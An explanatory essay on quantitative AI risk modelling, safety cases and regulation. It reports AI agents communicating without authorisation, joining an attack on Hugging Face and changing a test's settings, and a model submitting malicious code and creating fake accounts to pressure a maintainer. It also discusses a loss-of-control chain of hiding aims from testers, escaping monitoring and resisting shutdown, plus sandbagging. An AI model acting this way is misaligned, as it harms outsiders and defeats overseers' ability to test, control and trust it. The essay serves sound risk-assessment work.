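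In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published one of the most detailed methods for producing such a number, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Murray, Barrett and colleagues developed the method for cyberattacks. They first list possible attackers, targets and types of attack, which can be combined in 560 ways. From these they choose a few plausible and representative scenarios and split each into steps, much as an engineer builds a fault tree. They use past cases and expert advice to estimate each step as it would be without AI, then estimate how AI would change it.

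In an invented example, criminal groups break into small companies' computers and demand money. An attack succeeds only if the group gets in, goes unnoticed and persuades the company to pay.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attacks per group per year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of going unnoticed | 25% | 30% |
| Chance of being paid | 40% | 40% |
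| Loss per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Successful attacks per year | 4 | 13 |
| Expected loss per year | $2 million | $6.5 million |

No input rises by more than half, but the expected loss more than triples because the increases multiply. Someone who tested only whether AI helped the groups get in would miss most of the effect.

Experts estimate the figures in the second column using a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI models. Analysts rank the tasks by difficulty and choose about five. For each one, they ask the experts how likely the criminals would be to get in if this were the hardest task their model could reliably solve. An expert might answer 20 percent for the easiest of the five, 30 percent for the third and 45 percent for the hardest. When a company releases a new model, analysts can test it on the benchmark and use these answers to find the probability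 without asking the experts again.

Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess, so a computer repeats the calculation thousands of times with different values from those ranges. Suppose each of the six inputs in the second column has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of the true value. If the errors are independent, the 90 percent range for the expected loss runs from about $2.4 million to $17.5 million. If the inputs are all too high or all too low together, it runs from about $0.6 million to $74 million. Murray and colleagues partly account for such linked errors by taking all the values in each repetition from the same expert, since someone who overestimates one step may overestimate the others too.

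The method also treats the number of attackers and their success rate as independent, although more criminals would probably attack if attacks succeeded more often. It gives no probability to routes that the analysts failed to imagine, and Murray and colleagues warn that it probably underestimates the total when a few enormous losses dominate. The most serious shared error would come from the tests themselves. If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately performs badly, the estimates for every step will be too low.

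Breaking the forecast into steps still makes it easier to challenge. A critic of the example can accept the number of groups but dispute the 30 percent chance of getting in. Critics can also check the forecast against actual losses. If a model predicts a tenfold increase and nobody can find one, the analysts have to explain why.

### Three false estimates and one reviewer

Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review would catch bad estimates. They took 12 probabilities for the steps of an attack, altered three of them, rewrote the explanations to match, and sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert. They warned him that the scenario might contain false values, and he objected to all three altered probabilities.

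This is weak evidence that review works. A reviewer who notices only 37 percent of errors would still catch all three about one time in 20. He had also been warned to look for errors, and reviewers do not normally receive such a warning. The paper includes his comments on only the three false estimates, so readers cannot see whether he objected to any of the nine genuine ones.

Not all of his comments clearly support the original figures. The researchers had raised one estimate from 50 to 85 percent, and he suggested 60. They had raised another from 70 to 90 percent, and he called it "a little high", which could mean 85 percent, a figure closer to the false estimate than to the original. He clearly rejected the third, which they had cut from 90 to 25 percent. Even if he had agreed with the researchers exactly, their original figures could still be wrong, and they had marked the sources for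 all three as weak.

Experts are also scarce. One scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues tried having an AI model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this approach but warn that it is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose danger they are meant to measure. A model able to mislead its testers could also distort the estimates.

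### Why loss of control is harder to estimate

In the invented example, criminals were already attacking companies without AI, so analysts had a baseline to adjust. An accident in which an AI system escapes human control has no such baseline, because without AI the number of these accidents is zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero. Analysts therefore cannot use a ratio the way climate scientists do when they are unsure how often a heatwave will occur. They have to estimate the absolute probability of every step.

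They also disagree about what the steps are. In cybersecurity, analysts can consult a public catalog of techniques that real attackers have used, but Jackson and colleagues note that nobody has an equivalent for loss of control. One possible chain has five steps: a model acquires an aim its developers did not intend, hides it during testing, escapes monitoring, gains money or computing power, and resists attempts to stop it. If the steps are independent and each has a 10 percent chance, the chance of all five is one in 100,000. If the first step has a 10 percent chance but a model capable of it would almost certainly manage the rest, the chance of all five is close to 10 percent.

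The number of steps can bias the answer. A skeptic can lower the total by dividing the chain into more steps and giving each a modest probability, while someone who is worried can raise it by adding alternative routes to the same disaster. Analysts can partly guard against both by estimating the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and by asking people on each side to draw up a chain. Comparing the chains would at least show whether they disagree about the numbers or about how the disaster would happen.

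### Scenario models and Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent steps that depend on each other. It consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table for each effect that gives its probability under every combination of its causes. Murray and colleagues combine their steps using a simple version that leaves out many of the connections.

Suppose an attack has two steps, and the attackers are equally likely to have a powerful AI model or a weak one. Each step has a 50 percent chance of success with the powerful model and a 10 percent chance with the weak one, so the average is 30 percent. Multiplying the averages gives a 9 percent chance that both steps succeed, but the network gives 13 percent, because attackers who manage the first step probably have the powerful model. After seeing the first step succeed, an analyst should raise the chance of the second from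 30 to 43 percent.

Jackson and colleagues compared the two approaches after a workshop with 22 experts. People who had developed each approach helped write the report, so both had defenders. A network can show how several causes and safeguards together push a risk past a threshold. But an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

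A scenario model is easier to follow and check, but it covers only the scenarios that someone chose. Many workshop participants thought that current models may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A regulator has a reason to act if the modelled scenarios alone exceed the acceptable risk, because the missing ones can only raise the total. But a result below the limit does not show that the AI model is safe, since the missing scenarios could push the total over it.

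Participants generally expected to need several models. Two models may produce estimates of expected damage that differ tenfold and still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, which may be all a developer needs to know. This shared result is less convincing if both models rely on the same benchmark and the same few experts.

### Ranking the evidence

None of these models can give a reliable estimate from poor inputs. The best source depends partly on the type of harm, but benchmarks are generally the weakest, although SaferAI relies on them most. They are cheap to run, and analysts can apply them to every new AI model. But they measure only what the model can do in a test, whereas harm also depends on who uses it, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. Touzet and colleagues stress that a benchmark score can inform a risk estimate but not replace it.

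Researchers also build models with known flaws as test cases, which they call model organisms. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, did not. Because the researchers knew the answer, they could score the teams, much as seed questions let analysts score experts. Experiments like this can help estimate the chance that an audit would catch a flaw, but they cannot show how often ordinary training produces one.

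Controlled uplift trials are the best evidence about misuse. They measure uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm. Researchers randomly give some people an AI model and the rest only ordinary resources, then compare how well the two groups do.

One of the largest such trials took place between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to producing viruses. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that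 AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

An earlier trial by Anthropic gave a very different impression. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, people who used the model to write plans for acquiring biological weapons scored about 2.5 times as high as those who wrote plans without it. Planning is an earlier step than laboratory work, so an analyst who applied the factor of 2.5 to the whole chain would probably overstate how much AI could help a novice at that time.

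The laboratory trial does not prove safety either. It had so few successes that its main result is compatible with AI reducing the completion rate to about a fifth of the other group's or raising it to almost three times the other group's. The trial also provides little evidence about people with scientific training. It used models from mid-2025, so it does not establish an upper limit on what later models can do.

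Real incidents rank first for loss of control because they show what AI systems do when nobody is trying to elicit the behavior. They are less useful for misuse, where investigators often cannot tell how much the AI contributed. Jackson and colleagues also warn that developers may publicize successes and leave out failures. Even with an accurate count of incidents, analysts cannot calculate a rate unless they know how often people used the systems. In July 2026 the AI Office discussed with developers how data from real use could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such data could supply some of the missing usage totals.

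### Two incidents as precursors

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI has also said that on July 19 five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers and changed the settings of a test.

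The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a different kind of incident that month while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

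As far as is publicly known, the two incidents showed the following steps toward a larger harm:

| Step toward a larger harm | Hugging Face break-in | UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| AI got out of a closed environment | Yes | No, testers had given it internet access |
| Many agents worked together without permission | Yes | Not shown |
| AI attacked an outsider | Yes | Yes |
| AI tried to deceive a member of the public | Not shown | Yes |
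| AI pursued a lasting aim beyond its task | Not shown | Not shown |
| AI kept running despite attempts to stop it | Not shown | Not shown |
| Mass deaths or losses | No | No |

After these incidents, nobody can reasonably give the first four steps a negligible probability, but the remaining steps are still in dispute. To count the incidents as the NRC counts precursors, an analyst would need to estimate the chance that the remaining steps would have followed. A skeptic might put that chance at one in 100,000 for the Hugging Face break-in, and a worried observer at one in 100. The same incident would then add 1,000 times as much to the worried observer's estimate as to the skeptic's.

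The British institute also replayed its scenario many times. The replays give a rate of attack, which makes them more informative for a risk model than the single incident. The model attacked no less often when it was told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, although when asked separately it often described such an attack as harmful. This is evidence against the explanation that the model attacked only because it was treating everyone in the scenario as fictional. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. The lower rate might reflect better behavior, better recognition of tests, or both.

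Counting precursors also requires nearly complete reporting, which the law does not yet ensure. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such deception. Lawyers could dispute whether the break-in qualified. Under the European code, developers should consider near misses when they identify risks, but a leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

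### Safety cases and who writes them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that a model is safe to release to the public. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones, for example that the model cannot help novices make weapons, that its safeguards stop experts from misusing it, and that staff would notice if it tried to evade control. Each needs its own evidence, which can include the results of a risk model.

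A safety case regime puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to persuade the regulator that its system is safe enough. Missing evidence counts against the developer. In the benzene case, by contrast, the regulator had to find a significant risk before acting. Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

The European code comes close to requiring a safety case. Before releasing a model, a developer must give the AI Office a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. SB 53 requires less, since a developer must publish summaries of its assessments but does not have to convince the state that the risks are acceptable before a release.

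A complete safety case can require much more confidence in each claim than in the whole. If the case depends on ten independent claims and each has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent. To be 95 percent sure of the whole, the developer would need about 99.5 percent confidence in each claim. Backup safeguards can lower the confidence needed in each claim, provided they do not share a weakness.

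The main objection to safety cases is that developers write their own. They choose the claims, run many of the tests and lose money if the system is judged unsafe. This arrangement has failed with aircraft. In 2006 a British military Nimrod plane caught fire in the air, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the plane's safety case, prepared by its manufacturer, was full of errors and had missed the fire hazard. The people responsible had assumed from the start that the plane was safe, and they ended up just documenting that belief.

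Defenders reply that no outsider knows the system as well as its developer, and that a written argument gives critics something specific to attack. This defense holds only if critics have access, expertise and independence. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that developers produce the first risk model and that outside evaluators challenge it with their own information. They also said that an organization should not audit a developer to which it has previously sold services. The workshop report lists random assignment of evaluators as a possible safeguard, because it would prevent developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

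A regulator also needs enough staff to read the arguments. The experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).
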